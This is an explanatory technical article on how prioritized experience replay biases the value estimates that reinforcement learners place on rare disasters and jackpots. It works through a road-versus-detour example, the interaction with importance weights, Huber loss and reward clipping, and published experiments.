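# How Oversampling Rare Disasters in Replay Changes What Reinforcement Learners Value

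## What is experience replay, and how does it shape what a learner values?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many learners use a technique called experience replay, which means they store their experiences and train on them again later, often many times. The simplest version picks stored experiences at random, each with equal probability. Other versions favour experiences whose outcomes were far from what the learner predicted. Rare disasters tend to fit that description, so these learners may train on a single crash far more often than crashes occur. The extra training can keep a learner from forgetting a danger it rarely encounters, but it can also give the learner a wrong estimate of how much reward it stands to lose from that danger.

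### The road and the detour

Suppose a program chooses a car's route to work each morning. The road has no penalty on most days, but with probability 0.01 there is an accident with a penalty of 100, so the average penalty is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The detour always has a penalty of 2. If only the average matters, the road is better by 1 per trip.

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the standard terms. The junction where the car must turn is a state, and taking the road or the detour is an action. The reward is the number the learner receives after the action, which is 0 or −100 for the road and −2 for the detour. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A transition is one stored step of experience, made up of the state, the action, the reward and the next state.

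The learner doesn't know the accident rate. What it has is a value estimate for each action, also written Q-value: a prediction of the total future reward that follows, with distant rewards usually counting a little less than near ones. Learning means correcting that prediction. In Q-learning, the method behind most of the systems discussed below, the learner compares its old estimate with a fresher one, which it builds from the reward that just arrived and the best value estimate in the next state:

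$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

The gap δ is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of future rewards. The learner then adds a fraction η of this error to its estimate, so Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) + ηδ.

Suppose the estimate for the road is exactly right at −1, η is 0.1, and today there is an accident. The accident ends the trip, so the TD error has no next-state term. The error is −100 − (−1) = −99, and the new estimate is −1 + 0.1 × (−99) = −10.9, which makes the road look much worse than the detour. If the next drive is uneventful, its TD error is 0 − (−10.9) = 10.9, and the estimate rises to −9.81. It would take 17 uneventful drives in a row for the road to look better than the detour again.

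A learning rate of 0.1 is large for an outcome this noisy, and a smaller one would make the estimate jump less. But the upward and downward pushes balance at some point whatever the learning rate. When the estimate is −1, ninety-nine uneventful drives each push it up with an error of 1, and one accident pushes it down with an error of 99, so the pushes cancel. This is why the estimate hovers around the true average, but only if the learner trains on accidents about as often as they happen. If it trains on them more often, the balance point moves down.

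The next-state term passes changes in value back to earlier steps. For example, the commute might have an earlier step, leaving home by car, with a reward of 0. With γ at 0.99, the value of that step is 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99 as long as the road seems the best option at the junction. After the accident, the best option is the detour at −2, so the estimate for leaving home moves towards −1.98, even though nothing bad ever happened at home.

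### Why learners keep old transitions

After the accident, a learner that always follows its estimates takes the detour every morning. It collects no more uneventful drives, so it never gets the 17 it needs. Stored drives would work as well as new ones. Q-learning can use them because it is off-policy. As *Reinforcement Learning* explains, this means the update works on transitions from any source, including older versions of the learner's own policy.

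A replay buffer stores a learner's past transitions. Long-Ji Lin proposed the idea in 1992, and it became standard with the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play Atari games from the screen. A buffer lets each transition train the network several times, which matters when experience is hard to collect. It also breaks up runs of near-identical examples, such as consecutive moments in a game, which tend to destabilize a network that trains on them in order. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) adds a reason that applies directly to disasters: a learner that discards each transition after one update quickly forgets rare experiences that would be useful later.

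Uniform replay, which gives every stored transition the same chance of being drawn, is only a limited help with this. DQN's buffer held the last million transitions, and the learner drew 32 of them for every four new ones, so it replayed each about eight times before the transition dropped out. At that rate, a transition waits about 125,000 steps, on average, for its first replay. Schaul and colleagues found in their own runs that the learner first replayed many transitions long after it had encountered them, and never replayed some. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes buffer size as an effective half-life, which is a fair description of how a disaster stays available for a while and then drops out of the buffer.

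The problem is starker on the road, where a buffer that holds the last 100 drives contains no accident 37% of the time. A learner that trained on such a buffer for long enough would value the road at 0, as if it were perfectly safe. Even with one accident in the buffer, a batch of 32 random draws misses it nearly three-quarters of the time. Uniform replay is statistically unbiased, because other buffers contain two or three accidents and the average over all buffers is correct, but any particular learner has only one buffer.

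### Prioritized replay, step by step

Schaul and colleagues motivated their remedy with a toy problem called the Blind Cliffwalk, a row of states that each have a right and a wrong action. A wrong action ends the episode, and only an unbroken run of right ones earns a reward of 1. They filled a buffer by playing out every possible sequence of actions once. With 16 states, this gives 131,070 transitions, only one of which carries a reward. An oracle that always picked the most useful transition to replay needed exponentially fewer updates than uniform replay. Real learners have no oracle, so the researchers used the size of the TD error as a proxy for how much the learner could still learn from a transition.

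In the Cliffwalk, the rare transition is the only possible result of taking the right action in the last state, so replaying it more often only teaches the learner sooner what that action does. But on the road, an accident is one of two possible outcomes of the same action, so replaying it more often changes the mixture of outcomes on which the learner trains.

In a numerical example of the full algorithm, the buffer holds 100 drives, one of which includes an accident, and the value estimate for the road is −1.

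1. A new transition enters the buffer with the highest priority on record. The learner hasn't yet computed a TD error for it, and the high priority makes an early replay likely. Once an accident has set the record at 99, even a dull drive enters at 99 and stays there until its first replay.

2. The learner draws transition *i* with probability $P(i) = p_i^{\alpha} / \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}$. In the proportional version the priority $p_i$ is |δ| plus a tiny constant, which keeps every transition's chance above zero. The exponent alpha sets how strongly priorities count, and at alpha = 0 the scheme is uniform replay. Here the accident has priority 99 and each uneventful drive has priority 1. At alpha = 0.6 the accident counts as 99^0.6, about 15.8, against 1 for each of the others. It makes up 1% of the buffer and takes 13.7% of the draws.

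3. Each drawn transition receives an importance weight, $w_i = (N \cdot P(i))^{-\beta}$, where *N* is the number of stored transitions. The weight shrinks the update from a transition that the learner draws too often. The algorithm divides all weights by the largest one, so that they can only scale updates down. At beta = 0.4 the accident's weight is 0.33 and an uneventful drive's is 1.

4. The learner makes the usual update, multiplied by the weight. The accident now moves the estimate by 0.1 × 0.33 × (−99), or about −3.3, to −4.3. Without the weight it would have gone to −10.9.

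5. The TD error that the learner just computed becomes the transition's new priority. Only replayed transitions get this refresh. The 99 uneventful drives still carry a priority of 1, although their error is now 4.3.

6. Beta rises in a straight line over the course of training and reaches 1 at the end. At beta = 1 the accident's weight is 1/15.8, which exactly offsets its extra draws. At 0.4 the accident keeps about five times its fair pull.

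Schaul and colleagues did not correct fully from the start. They hypothesized that a small bias does little harm until the estimates begin to settle, because early in training the policy, the states the learner visits and the update targets are all changing anyway. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026) point out in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* that many implementations of the correction divide each weight by the largest one in the current batch, which changes the average update. With a batch of one, every weight equals 1 and beta has no effect.

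Another version, rank-based replay, sorts the buffer by |δ| and gives the transition in position *k* a priority of 1/*k*, so only the order of the errors matters. With the alpha of 0.7 that the researchers chose for this version, the accident takes about 9.5% of the draws, and it would take the same share if the loss were 10,000. Under the proportional version, an accident with a loss of 10,000 would take 72% of the draws while the estimate stood at −1. Rank-based replay thus limits how far one enormous loss can dominate training, but its sampling probabilities don't reflect how large the loss was.

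### The Atari results and the warnings that came with them

In 2015, DQN with prioritized replay beat DQN with uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. The median score, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, rose from 48% to 106%. That comparison used an early rank-based version without importance weights. Schaul and colleagues also added prioritized replay to Double DQN, a stronger learner that corrects DQN's habit of overestimating values. With alpha at 0.6 and beta starting at 0.4, the proportional version did better there than uniform replay on 42 of 57 games and raised the median from 111% to 128%. It matched the uniform learner's final performance after 38% of the training time. The scores come from a single training run per game, so the result on any one game could be luck, though luck is a hard way to explain better scores on 42 of 57 games.

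The result can't show how the method handles a rare, very large loss, because the Atari learners clipped every reward and every TD error to the range from −1 to 1. In the road example, the same clipping would reduce the accident's loss from 100 to 1 and the average loss to 0.01, so the risk would nearly disappear before replay begins. The researchers suspected that clipping explained why the rank-based and proportional versions performed alike, since it removes the outliers that the two would have handled differently.

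They introduced random draws partly because a greedy scheme, which always replays the transition with the largest error, is sensitive to noise spikes. But the draws still depend on the size of the TD error, and they warned that this can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy or a transition is unlearnable. The accident on the road is unlearnable in this sense. A learner that has the road's value exactly right still gets an error of 99 every time it replays the accident, even though it has nothing left to learn from it. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, compare this to the "noisy TV" problem, a thought experiment in which a learner that seeks novelty gets stuck in front of a screen of static because it mistakes noise for new information.

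Schaul and colleagues warned that prioritized replay introduces bias because it changes the distribution of training data "in an uncontrolled fashion", and so changes the values to which the estimates converge. When they ran the rank-based version with full correction for this bias throughout, learning started more slowly but was less likely to settle too early on a poor policy, and it sometimes ended better. They also tried favouring good surprises over bad ones of the same size, because things can go worse than expected in many ways and better in few. Their preliminary tests were inconclusive, and they noted that the games they studied were nearly deterministic. Such games do little to test how the method handles randomness, its known weakness. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof built a much harder test, in which the learner chooses between a certain reward of 2 and a gamble that pays 100 with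 probability 0.01. This is the road example with a jackpot in place of the accident.

### How common the method is now

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues call prioritized replay a standard technique of deep reinforcement learning, while Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) write in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* that uniform sampling remains by far the most common choice. They count six extra settings that users must tune for prioritized replay, and describe the comparisons since 2015 as mixed. The two descriptions of its popularity can both be right, because most learners with a buffer don't prioritize, and those that do mostly use TD errors in the way Schaul and colleagues proposed.

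Software libraries are also split on prioritized replay. The DQN in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, leaves it out, while an example DQN configuration in the documentation of RLlib, the Ray project's reinforcement learning library, uses a prioritized buffer with alpha and beta both set to 0.5. The method has lasted in agents built to score well on Atari. Rainbow, which combined six improvements to DQN, used it, as did the large distributed systems Ape-X and R2D2. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, kept it in an agent that far outscored Rainbow on a desktop computer, but lowered alpha to 0.2. In the road example, that would cut the accident's share of the draws from 13.7% to about 2.5%. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still lists the 2015 settings, an alpha of 0.6 and a beta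 of 0.4, for its Atari experiments.

Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* that the dominant reinforcement learning methods for language models use each batch of experience for one update and then discard it, so there is no buffer for priorities to distort. When the researchers added ordinary prioritized replay, results consistently got worse. They attribute this to stale priorities, because a large model changes so much with each update that an experience that was once surprising soon stops being informative but keeps its high rank. Making priorities fade with age fixed this, and their version beat training without replay by 46% on a web-search task. For models that train on problems with checkable answers, *Beyond Normalization* (2026) most often replays the problems where its estimate of the model's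 accuracy is furthest off. Replay is starting to be used in language-model training, but evidence about TD-error priorities comes almost entirely from learners that play games or control machines.

### Three senses of "value"

In reinforcement learning, a value is the learner's estimate of future reward. Researchers can read this number from the program and compare it with the average reward that actually follows. If the estimate for the road is −5, it is wrong by 4.

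What a learner values can also mean the preferences shown in its choices. In this sense, a learner that takes the detour prefers it. A change in its estimates doesn't always change its preferences. If replay lowers the road's estimate from −1 to −1.5, the learner still takes the road and an observer would notice no difference, but at −2.1 it switches to the detour. A learner can also prefer the detour when all its estimates are accurate, because its designers built in risk aversion, a preference for less variable or less dangerous outcomes even at a lower average reward. An observer therefore can't tell from choices alone whether replay has distorted the learner's estimates.

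"Value" can also mean what a person cares about or would defend on reflection. Replay experiments on machines don't measure this. The closest thing a learner has to it is the reward function, which the designers fix and replay doesn't alter. However often the learner rehearses the accident, the penalty stays at 100. Rehearsal changes how much reward the learner predicts from taking the road, and so may change its choice.

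Evidence from machines can therefore cover both value estimates and choices. In animals and people, researchers can't read Q-values directly. They observe choices, brain activity and, in people, self-reports, and infer the estimates by fitting models. The brain activity they observe includes hippocampal replay, the reactivation of past experience that loosely inspired the replay buffer.

### When is a learner overcautious, miscalibrated or brittle?

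These words are easy to use as insults, so each needs a test.

A learner is overcautious if it gives up reward to avoid a danger when its objective doesn't justify the sacrifice. *Reinforcement Learning* defines regret as the difference in expected reward between the learner's policy and a reference policy. In the road example, a learner whose objective is the average cost has a regret of 1 per trip if it takes the detour. A reckless learner also has regret, so a learner counts as overcautious only if its loss comes from choosing the safer option. The objective must also be stated before the test. If the designers would accept a cost of 3 per trip to rule out accidents, a learner that takes the detour at a cost of 2 is following their objective.

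Miscalibration concerns probabilities. A learner is calibrated if, when it predicts a 1% chance of an accident, an accident follows about 1% of the time. The term fits a safety critic, a learned predictor of the chance that a state or action leads to a safety violation. It doesn't strictly fit a value estimate, which combines how likely an outcome is with how good or bad it is. A value estimate can instead be checked against the average reward that follows. Both checks take a lot of data when events are rare. The chance of 100 drives without an accident is 37% if the true accident rate is 1% per drive and 13% if it is 2%, so 100 accident-free drives are only weak evidence about which rate is right.

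A learner is brittle if its performance drops sharply after a small change that doesn't alter the right choice. The change can be in the world or in the training, such as a slightly different alpha or a new random seed. To test for brittleness, the tester names the change in advance, applies it to a prioritized learner and an otherwise identical uniform one, and compares the drops. For example, a learner whose estimate for the road has slipped to −1.9 still correctly takes the road when the detour's reward is −2, so its regret is zero. If the detour gets a little faster and its reward rises to −1.8, the learner switches to it, even though the road is still better with an average reward of −1. From then on, the learner loses an average of 0.8 per trip. A learner with an accurate estimate would stay on the road until the detour's reward rose above −1.

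## How does oversampling a rare disaster change its learned value?

In the road example, one accident among 100 stored drives made up 13.7% of the draws under prioritized replay. The effect of those extra draws on the road's estimated value depends on which other draws they replace. If they replace draws of other actions, the learner usually just learns the road's value sooner. But if they replace uneventful drives on the same road, the learner trains as if accidents there were more common than they are.

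### Two effects in one sampling formula

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof separate these effects by sorting the buffer into groups, each of which holds all the stored transitions with the same state and action. Write $u_i = p_i^{\alpha}$ for the sampling mass of transition *i*, $s_g$ for the total mass of its group and *S* for the total mass of the buffer. The sampling formula then splits into two factors:

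$$P(i) = \frac{u_i}{S} = \frac{s_g}{S} \times \frac{u_i}{s_g}$$

The factor $s_g/S$ is the chance that the learner draws from this group. It sets the between-group allocation, which is how much training each state-action pair gets. The factor $u_i/s_g$ is the chance of drawing this transition, given that the draw comes from its group. Under uniform replay, that chance is $1/n_g$ for every transition in a group of $n_g$. Within-group selection is any departure from these equal chances.

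Suppose the buffer also holds 100 detour drives, and the learner estimates the detour's value at −3 when the true value is −2. Each detour drive then has a TD error of 1 and a mass of 1, for a total of 100. On the road, each uneventful drive has a mass of 1 and the accident has a mass of 15.8 (with alpha at 0.6), for a total of 114.8. The road therefore gets 53% of the draws instead of 50%. But within the road group, the accident gets 13.7% of the draws instead of 1%, and the average outcome across those draws is −13.7 instead of −1.

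Importance weights shrink the updates without changing how often each transition is drawn. Sampling and weighting together have the same effect as giving each transition a mass of $u_i^{1-\beta}$ instead of $u_i$. At $\beta = 0.4$, the accident counts as much as 5.2 uneventful drives, or 5% of the group's total mass, and the updates push the estimate towards −5.0. At $\beta = 1$, every transition counts equally and the updates push the estimate towards the correct value, −1.

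The within-group bias is zero if all transitions in the group have the same priority, or if priority is uncorrelated with the outcome. Neither condition holds on the road, because the accident is both the worst outcome and the most surprising one. *Replay For Safety* (2021) argues more generally that choosing which experiences to replay changes the distribution of rewards and next states the learner sees, and proposes changing it deliberately.

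### When replay order changes only the speed

Suppose another route crosses a collapsed bridge, so that every trip ends in an accident with a penalty of 100. The learner keeps a table with a separate value estimate for each state and action. The estimate for the bridge starts at 0, and with a learning rate of 0.1, each replay moves it a tenth of the remaining distance to the true value of −100. After 22 replays it is within 10 of that value. A learner that replays the bridge ten times as often reaches that point in a tenth of the time. Both learners end at −100 because every replay of the bridge has the same outcome, so extra replays don't change the average.

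The same is true for earlier steps. The target for an earlier step keeps changing until the estimate for the next state settles. The learner only needs to keep replaying every state-action pair from time to time.

Li and Littman (2008) proved a similar result for prioritized sweeping, the planning method that inspired prioritized replay, in *Prioritized Sweeping Converges to the Optimal Value Function*. Prioritized sweeping first updates the states whose values are likely to change most. It reaches the correct values even when outcomes are random, because each update uses a model of the environment to average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Its priorities therefore affect how often each state is updated, but not how much each outcome counts in an update. Prioritized replay also updates the most surprising places first, but it trains on one stored outcome at a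 time, so its priorities also determine which outcomes it trains on.

A sampling rule distorts learned values when it favours some random outcomes over others. Random outcomes alone don't cause this distortion. Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay*, proved that Q-learning with a table and uniform replay converges to the optimal values even when rewards and next states are random, provided the learner keeps visiting every state-action pair.

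Allocating draws between groups by TD error is wasteful when outcomes are random. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues split the expected squared TD error into the squared distance between the estimate and the true mean, which learning can remove, and the variance of the outcomes, which it can't. On the road the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99. When every estimate in the table is right, the detour's TD errors are zero but the road's squared TD errors still average 99, so nearly all the draws go to the road. In a table this wastes computation but doesn't bias the detour's estimate.

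### Why a neural network is different

A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so training on one state also changes its estimates for others. When the network can't fit every state exactly, the amount of training each state gets influences which states have larger errors.

Suppose there are 100 bridges, one of which has collapsed, and the network's input doesn't distinguish them. Each bridge's outcome is perfectly predictable, and a table with 100 entries would learn them all correctly under any replay order. The network can only produce one estimate for all 100, so this is the road example again with a 1% accident rate, and drawing the collapsed bridge more often lowers the estimate for the 99 sound ones. Oversampling is therefore within-group selection for the network, although it would be harmless between-group allocation in a table.

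Panahi and colleagues saw a related problem in a row of 50 states where the only reward is 1 for reaching the far end. The learner had to estimate each state's value under random movement. With a table, prioritized replay learned faster than uniform replay. With a small network, a simplified version without importance weights became less accurate early in training before it improved. The researchers suspected that the network trained so much on the final, rewarded transition that it overestimated the neighbouring states, which then had large TD errors and were replayed more often. In support of this, the early rise in error shrank when they made less frequent updates to the copy of the network that supplies next-state estimates. The full 2015 algorithm didn't show the rise, so the finding may apply more to careless prioritization than to the version most people use.

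### Prioritized replay as a change of loss

The calculation of −5.0 above assumed fixed priorities. In practice, the priorities change as the estimate falls, because the accident becomes less surprising and the uneventful drives become more surprising. It is easier to find where the estimate settles if we express prioritized replay as a change in the loss, the function of the error that training is meant to minimize.

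Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved that if a learner uses the loss $\frac{1}{\tau}|\delta|^{\tau}$ with prioritized replay, its average update is the same, up to a constant factor, as with uniform replay and a loss of power

$$\tau + \alpha - \alpha\beta$$

The proof multiplies three quantities. The gradient of a loss of power τ has a magnitude proportional to $|\delta|^{\tau-1}$. Prioritized replay samples the transition with probability proportional to $|\delta|^{\alpha}$. The importance weight divides the update by a factor proportional to $|\delta|^{\alpha\beta}$. The product is proportional to $|\delta|^{\tau-1+\alpha-\alpha\beta}$, which matches the gradient of a loss with the power given above.

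Squared loss has τ = 2, so prioritized replay raises the power to $m = 2 + \alpha(1-\beta)$. With α = 1 and no importance weights (β = 0), m is 3. Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, also proved this case for supervised learning, where the training targets are fixed.

Only a power of 2 gives the mean for every distribution of outcomes. With squared loss, each outcome pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance, so the pulls cancel where the distances above and below have the same total, which is at the mean. With a power of 1, every outcome pulls equally hard, so the estimate settles at the median, which on the road is 0. With a power of 3, an outcome ten times as far away pulls a hundred times as hard, which moves the estimate past the mean towards the extreme outcome. As the power grows without limit,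 the estimate approaches the midpoint between the best and worst outcomes, which on the road is −50, however rare accidents are.

A higher power in the loss also has an advantage, since Pan and colleagues proved that a cubic loss reduces large errors faster than a squared one. In their example, 1,000 training examples each start with an error of 2, and the cubic loss brings the total error from 2,000 down to 570 faster. Its updates weaken once errors fall below 1, so the advantage applies to early training. This fits the 2015 schedule, which corrects the bias only gradually, but the same change in the loss causes both the faster learning and the bias.

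The theorem is about the average update, and two methods with the same average update can still learn differently. Fujimoto and colleagues compared two such methods, one with prioritized draws and the other with uniform draws and a matching loss. They found no meaningful difference on five simulated robot-control tasks. On ten Atari games, the method with prioritized draws beat ordinary prioritized replay by 53% on average, while the method with uniform draws beat it by 4.5%.

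### The road with squared loss

Let *v* be the learned cost of the road, which is the value estimate without its minus sign. An accident costs *C* = 100 and has probability *p* = 0.01. The error is *C* − *v* for an accident and *v* for an uneventful drive, so the pulls balance when

$$p\,(C - v)^{m-1} = (1-p)\,v^{m-1}$$

Solving for *v* gives

$$v = \frac{C}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/(m-1)}}$$

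| Replay settings | Power m | Accident's share of draws once the estimate settles | Learned cost (true average: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform replay | 2 | 1% | 1.0 |
| alpha 0.6, beta 1 | 2 | 13.7% | 1.0 |
| alpha 0.6, beta 0.4 | 2.36 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| alpha 0.6, beta 0 | 2.6 | 5.4% | 5.4 |
| alpha 1, beta 0 | 3 | 9.1% | 9.1 |

With alpha at 0.6 and beta at 0.4, the usual starting values, the estimate settles at −3.3. This is less extreme than the −5.0 from frozen priorities. As the estimate falls from −1 to −3.3, the error on each uneventful drive grows to 3.3, so these drives are replayed more often, which partly offsets the distortion.

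If the detour has a penalty of 2, this learner avoids the road and does worse by an average of 1 per trip than if it took the road, so it is overcautious by the test in the previous section. It switches to the road when the road's learned penalty falls below 2, which at this alpha happens when beta is just under 0.7. If beta rises in a straight line from 0.4 to 1 and the estimate keeps up with it, the learner starts choosing correctly about halfway through training. If the detour's penalty were 4, the estimate would be just as wrong, but the learner would make the right choice throughout.

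The accident's share of draws is a poor guide to how distorted the learned value is. At beta = 1 the accident takes 13.7% of the draws, more than in any other row, yet the learned value is exactly right. Oversampling with full correction also makes the estimate jump around less, because the learner trains on the accident more often, in smaller steps. When the estimate is right, the typical random swing in a single update, before multiplying by the learning rate, is about 10 under uniform replay and 2.9 with alpha at 0.6 and beta at 1. The objection to oversampling disasters therefore applies only when the correction is incomplete.

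The learned cost is proportional to *C*, so the degree of exaggeration doesn't depend on how bad the accident is. A road with a 1% chance of losing 10,000 has a true average cost of 100, and the learner estimates it at 330, again 3.3 times the true value. The exaggeration grows as accidents become rarer. At the same settings, the learned cost is 1.7 times the true cost if accidents happen on 10% of drives and 6.2 times if they happen on 0.1%. If accidents happen on half of all drives, the learner doesn't exaggerate the cost, because both outcomes are equally far from the mean and get equal priority.

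The distortion from rank-based replay isn't self-limiting, even though an enormous error gets no more priority than the top rank allows. Accidents still have the largest errors as the uneventful drives become more surprising, so they stay at the top of the ranking. With the 2015 settings for this version (alpha 0.7, beta 0.5), the learned cost in a large buffer is about 5.0. The theorem doesn't cover this version, but the calculation is simple because the ranks don't change as the estimate moves.

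### Huber loss can reverse the error

These figures assume squared loss. DQN and many of its successors use Huber loss, which matches squared loss for errors up to a threshold, usually 1, and caps the gradient for larger errors. With that threshold, an accident with an error near 100 produces a gradient of magnitude 1.

Under uniform replay, accidents on 1% of drives pull the estimate down with a strength of 1, and uneventful drives on the other 99% pull it up with a strength of *v*, the learned cost. These balance when 0.99*v* = 0.01, so *v* is 1/99, or about 0.01. The learner underestimates the cost a hundredfold even though replay samples each outcome at its true frequency. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof work through the same calculation for a rare gain.

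Fujimoto and colleagues' theorem also covers this case, with τ = 1 for errors above the threshold and τ = 2 for errors below it. At alpha = 0.6 and beta = 0.4 the balance becomes

$$0.01\,(100 - v)^{0.36} = 0.99\,v^{1.36}$$

and the learned cost is about 0.12. Oversampling the accident has made the estimate more than ten times larger, but it is still only about an eighth of the true cost. If the detour costs 0.5, this learner takes the road and loses an average of 0.5 per trip. It trains on accidents far more often than they happen, and it is reckless.

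This also reverses the effect of the importance weights, so the standard correction makes the estimate worse. Raising beta to 1 takes the learned cost from 0.12 back down to 0.01. With alpha at 1 and beta at 0, the setting that gave the largest exaggeration under squared loss, the Huber learner's cost is exactly 1.0 because the extra draws make up for the pull that the cap removed. Fujimoto and colleagues use this relationship to argue that designers should choose the loss and the sampling rule together, and that prioritized replay can be unbiased without importance weights if the loss is right.

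The scale of the rewards also affects the learned value. Suppose the designers divide every reward by 100, so that the penalty is 1 for an accident and 0.02 for the detour. No error is now above the threshold, so Huber loss behaves exactly like squared loss. At the usual starting settings, the learner estimates the road's penalty at 0.033, or 3.3 in the old units, and wrongly takes the detour. Before the change, it estimated the penalty at 0.12 in the old units and took the road. The learner has gone from understating the danger to overstating it, although the road and the replay settings are the same. The direction of the error would therefore be hard to predict from alpha and beta alone.

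Reward clipping, as in the 2015 Atari learners, has a more drastic effect. It turns both the accident's reward of −100 and the worse detour's reward of −2 into −1. At alpha = 0.6 and beta = 0.4, the learned value of the road is then −0.033, so the learner takes the road whether the detour's reward is −2 or −0.5. It would do the same if the accident's reward were −10,000. No choice of priorities or weights can fix this, because the learner never trains on the size of the accident's penalty.

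### Rare jackpots get the same treatment

The priority is the absolute value of the TD error, so good and bad surprises of the same size get the same priority. Reversing the sign of every reward in the road example turns the accident into a 1% chance of winning 100, and the learned value changes from −3.3 to 3.3. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof built a choice between this gamble and a certain reward of 2. A learner with squared loss and the usual starting settings prefers the gamble, which earns 1 less on average. With Huber loss, it would undervalue the gamble at 0.12, just as it underestimates the danger of the road.

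Prioritized replay with squared loss exaggerates whichever outcome is rare and extreme, so the same learner can be overcautious on the road and overeager at the gamble. This differs from risk aversion, which penalizes variability. If a road has a 1% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of winning 100, the two exaggerations cancel and the learner correctly estimates 0. A coin flip between losing nothing and losing 200 has a far higher variance than the original road, but the learner correctly values it at −100.

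### How the error reaches earlier states

The error also spreads through bootstrapping, the use of next-state estimates in the update targets. If the road is the only route to work, a learned cost of 3.3 at the junction leads to a learned cost at home of 0.99 × 3.3, or about 3.3, when the true cost there is 0.99. Ten steps before the junction, the value estimate would still be too low by about 2.1. Replaying those earlier steps copies the error backwards in any order, even if the steps are completely predictable.

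Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, give an identity that shows how priorities speed this up. Writing $Q^{\pi}$ for the true values under the learner's policy, the TD error splits into two estimation errors:

$$\delta = \left[Q^{\pi}(s,a) - Q(s,a)\right] + \gamma\left[Q(s',a') - Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

Suppose the estimate for home is correct and the estimate for the road has just fallen to −3.3. The first bracket is zero and the second is −2.3, so the transition from home to the junction has a TD error of about −2.3. The transition therefore gets a high priority, and replaying it makes the estimate for home wrong. Once that estimate has also fallen to about −3.3, the two brackets cancel and the TD error is zero. The transition then has a low priority even though both estimates are wrong. The identity is exact only where outcomes are predictable.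 On the road itself, the TD error also includes chance variation in the outcome of each drive.

Disasters and jackpots are no longer symmetric here, because the target uses the best available action. When there is a detour at −2, an exaggerated danger on the road can't push the value of the junction below −2, so the estimate at home can't fall below −1.98. But if the junction offers the gamble or a certain 2, the learner picks the overvalued gamble and passes its full 3.3 back to home, where the true value is 1.98. A good alternative therefore limits the error from an exaggerated disaster, at least in earlier states, but doesn't limit the error from an exaggerated jackpot unless the alternative's own value is even higher.

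Some learners use one network, the actor, to choose actions by following the value estimates of another, the critic. Saglam and colleagues argue that training the actor on transitions with large TD errors is a mistake because the critic is often least accurate there. They blame this for the poor record of prioritized replay in robot control, while Fujimoto and colleagues blame the bias towards outliers under squared loss. Both explanations could be true, since the bias affects the critic's value estimates and Saglam's problem affects how the actor uses them.

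### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 3.3 assumes that every priority is up to date, which is rarely true in a real buffer. If the uneventful drives still have the priority of 1 they had when the estimate was −1, the updates push the estimate towards −5.0 instead of −3.3. New drives have the opposite effect, because they enter at the highest priority so far and most of them are uneventful. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly new drives arrive and how often the learner replays old ones. The theorem also leaves out the small constant that keeps every transition's chance of being replayed above zero, but this omission makes almost no difference here.

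It also assumes that the importance weights keep their proportions from one batch to the next. Dividing them by the largest weight in the whole buffer rescales the updates without moving the balance point. Dividing by the largest weight in each batch can move it, and with one transition per batch the learned cost is 5.4, as if beta were 0. With 32 road drives per batch, nearly every batch contains an uneventful drive, which has the largest weight, so the divisor hardly varies and the learned cost stays close to 3.3. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof add that two methods with the same average update can behave differently under Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts the size of each step according to past updates.

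For rare disasters, the most important assumption is that the buffer is representative. The calculation used exactly one accident per 100 drives. If a buffer of 100 drives has no accident, the learned cost is 0 under any replay rule, because a learner can't oversample an accident it hasn't stored. With two accidents, the learned cost is 5.4. Even at beta = 1, prioritized replay only recovers the buffer's average, which is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. Szlak and Shamir faced the same difficulty in their proof for uniform replay. Errors from fresh experience average out to zero, but errors from replay don't, because the learner draws from the outcomes it happened to store. Their guarantee depends on a steady supply of new experience and weakens as the learner does more replay per real step.

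## What happens in experiments when rare outcomes are oversampled?

The calculations so far assume the learner has a single estimate and trains until it converges. In practice, a learner fits a network to targets that change during training, and its actions determine what enters the buffer, so the bias could be larger or smaller than predicted. Experiments with random outcomes mostly agree with the calculations when the problem is simple, but very few check whether the learner avoids a risk it should accept.

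### Drawn to a bad gamble

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof trained a small network on their choice between a certain reward of 2 and the gamble with a 1% chance of 100. They used squared loss, an alpha of 0.6 and a beta that rose from 0.4 towards 1 over 50,000 steps, and they regularly paused training to test which option the learner preferred. They did this ten times for each kind of replay, with different random seeds.

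The average test reward over all of training was 1.97 with uniform replay, close to the maximum of 2, and 1.59 with prioritized replay (standard error 0.04). Since the gamble earns 1 on average, a score of 1.59 means the learner preferred the gamble in about 40% of the tests. By the end of training, every run with either kind of replay chose the certain reward. These results roughly match the previous section's formula, which predicts a switch to the certain reward about halfway through training.

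The researchers also measured the bias in separate runs with beta fixed at 0.4. The jackpot's share of the gamble's draws was 6.2 percentage points above its share of the buffer, and the target value of the weighted updates was 2.4 too high. The formula gives 6.1 points and 2.3, respectively. The learner never recovered in these runs, and its average reward was 1.02, almost exactly what always gambling earns.

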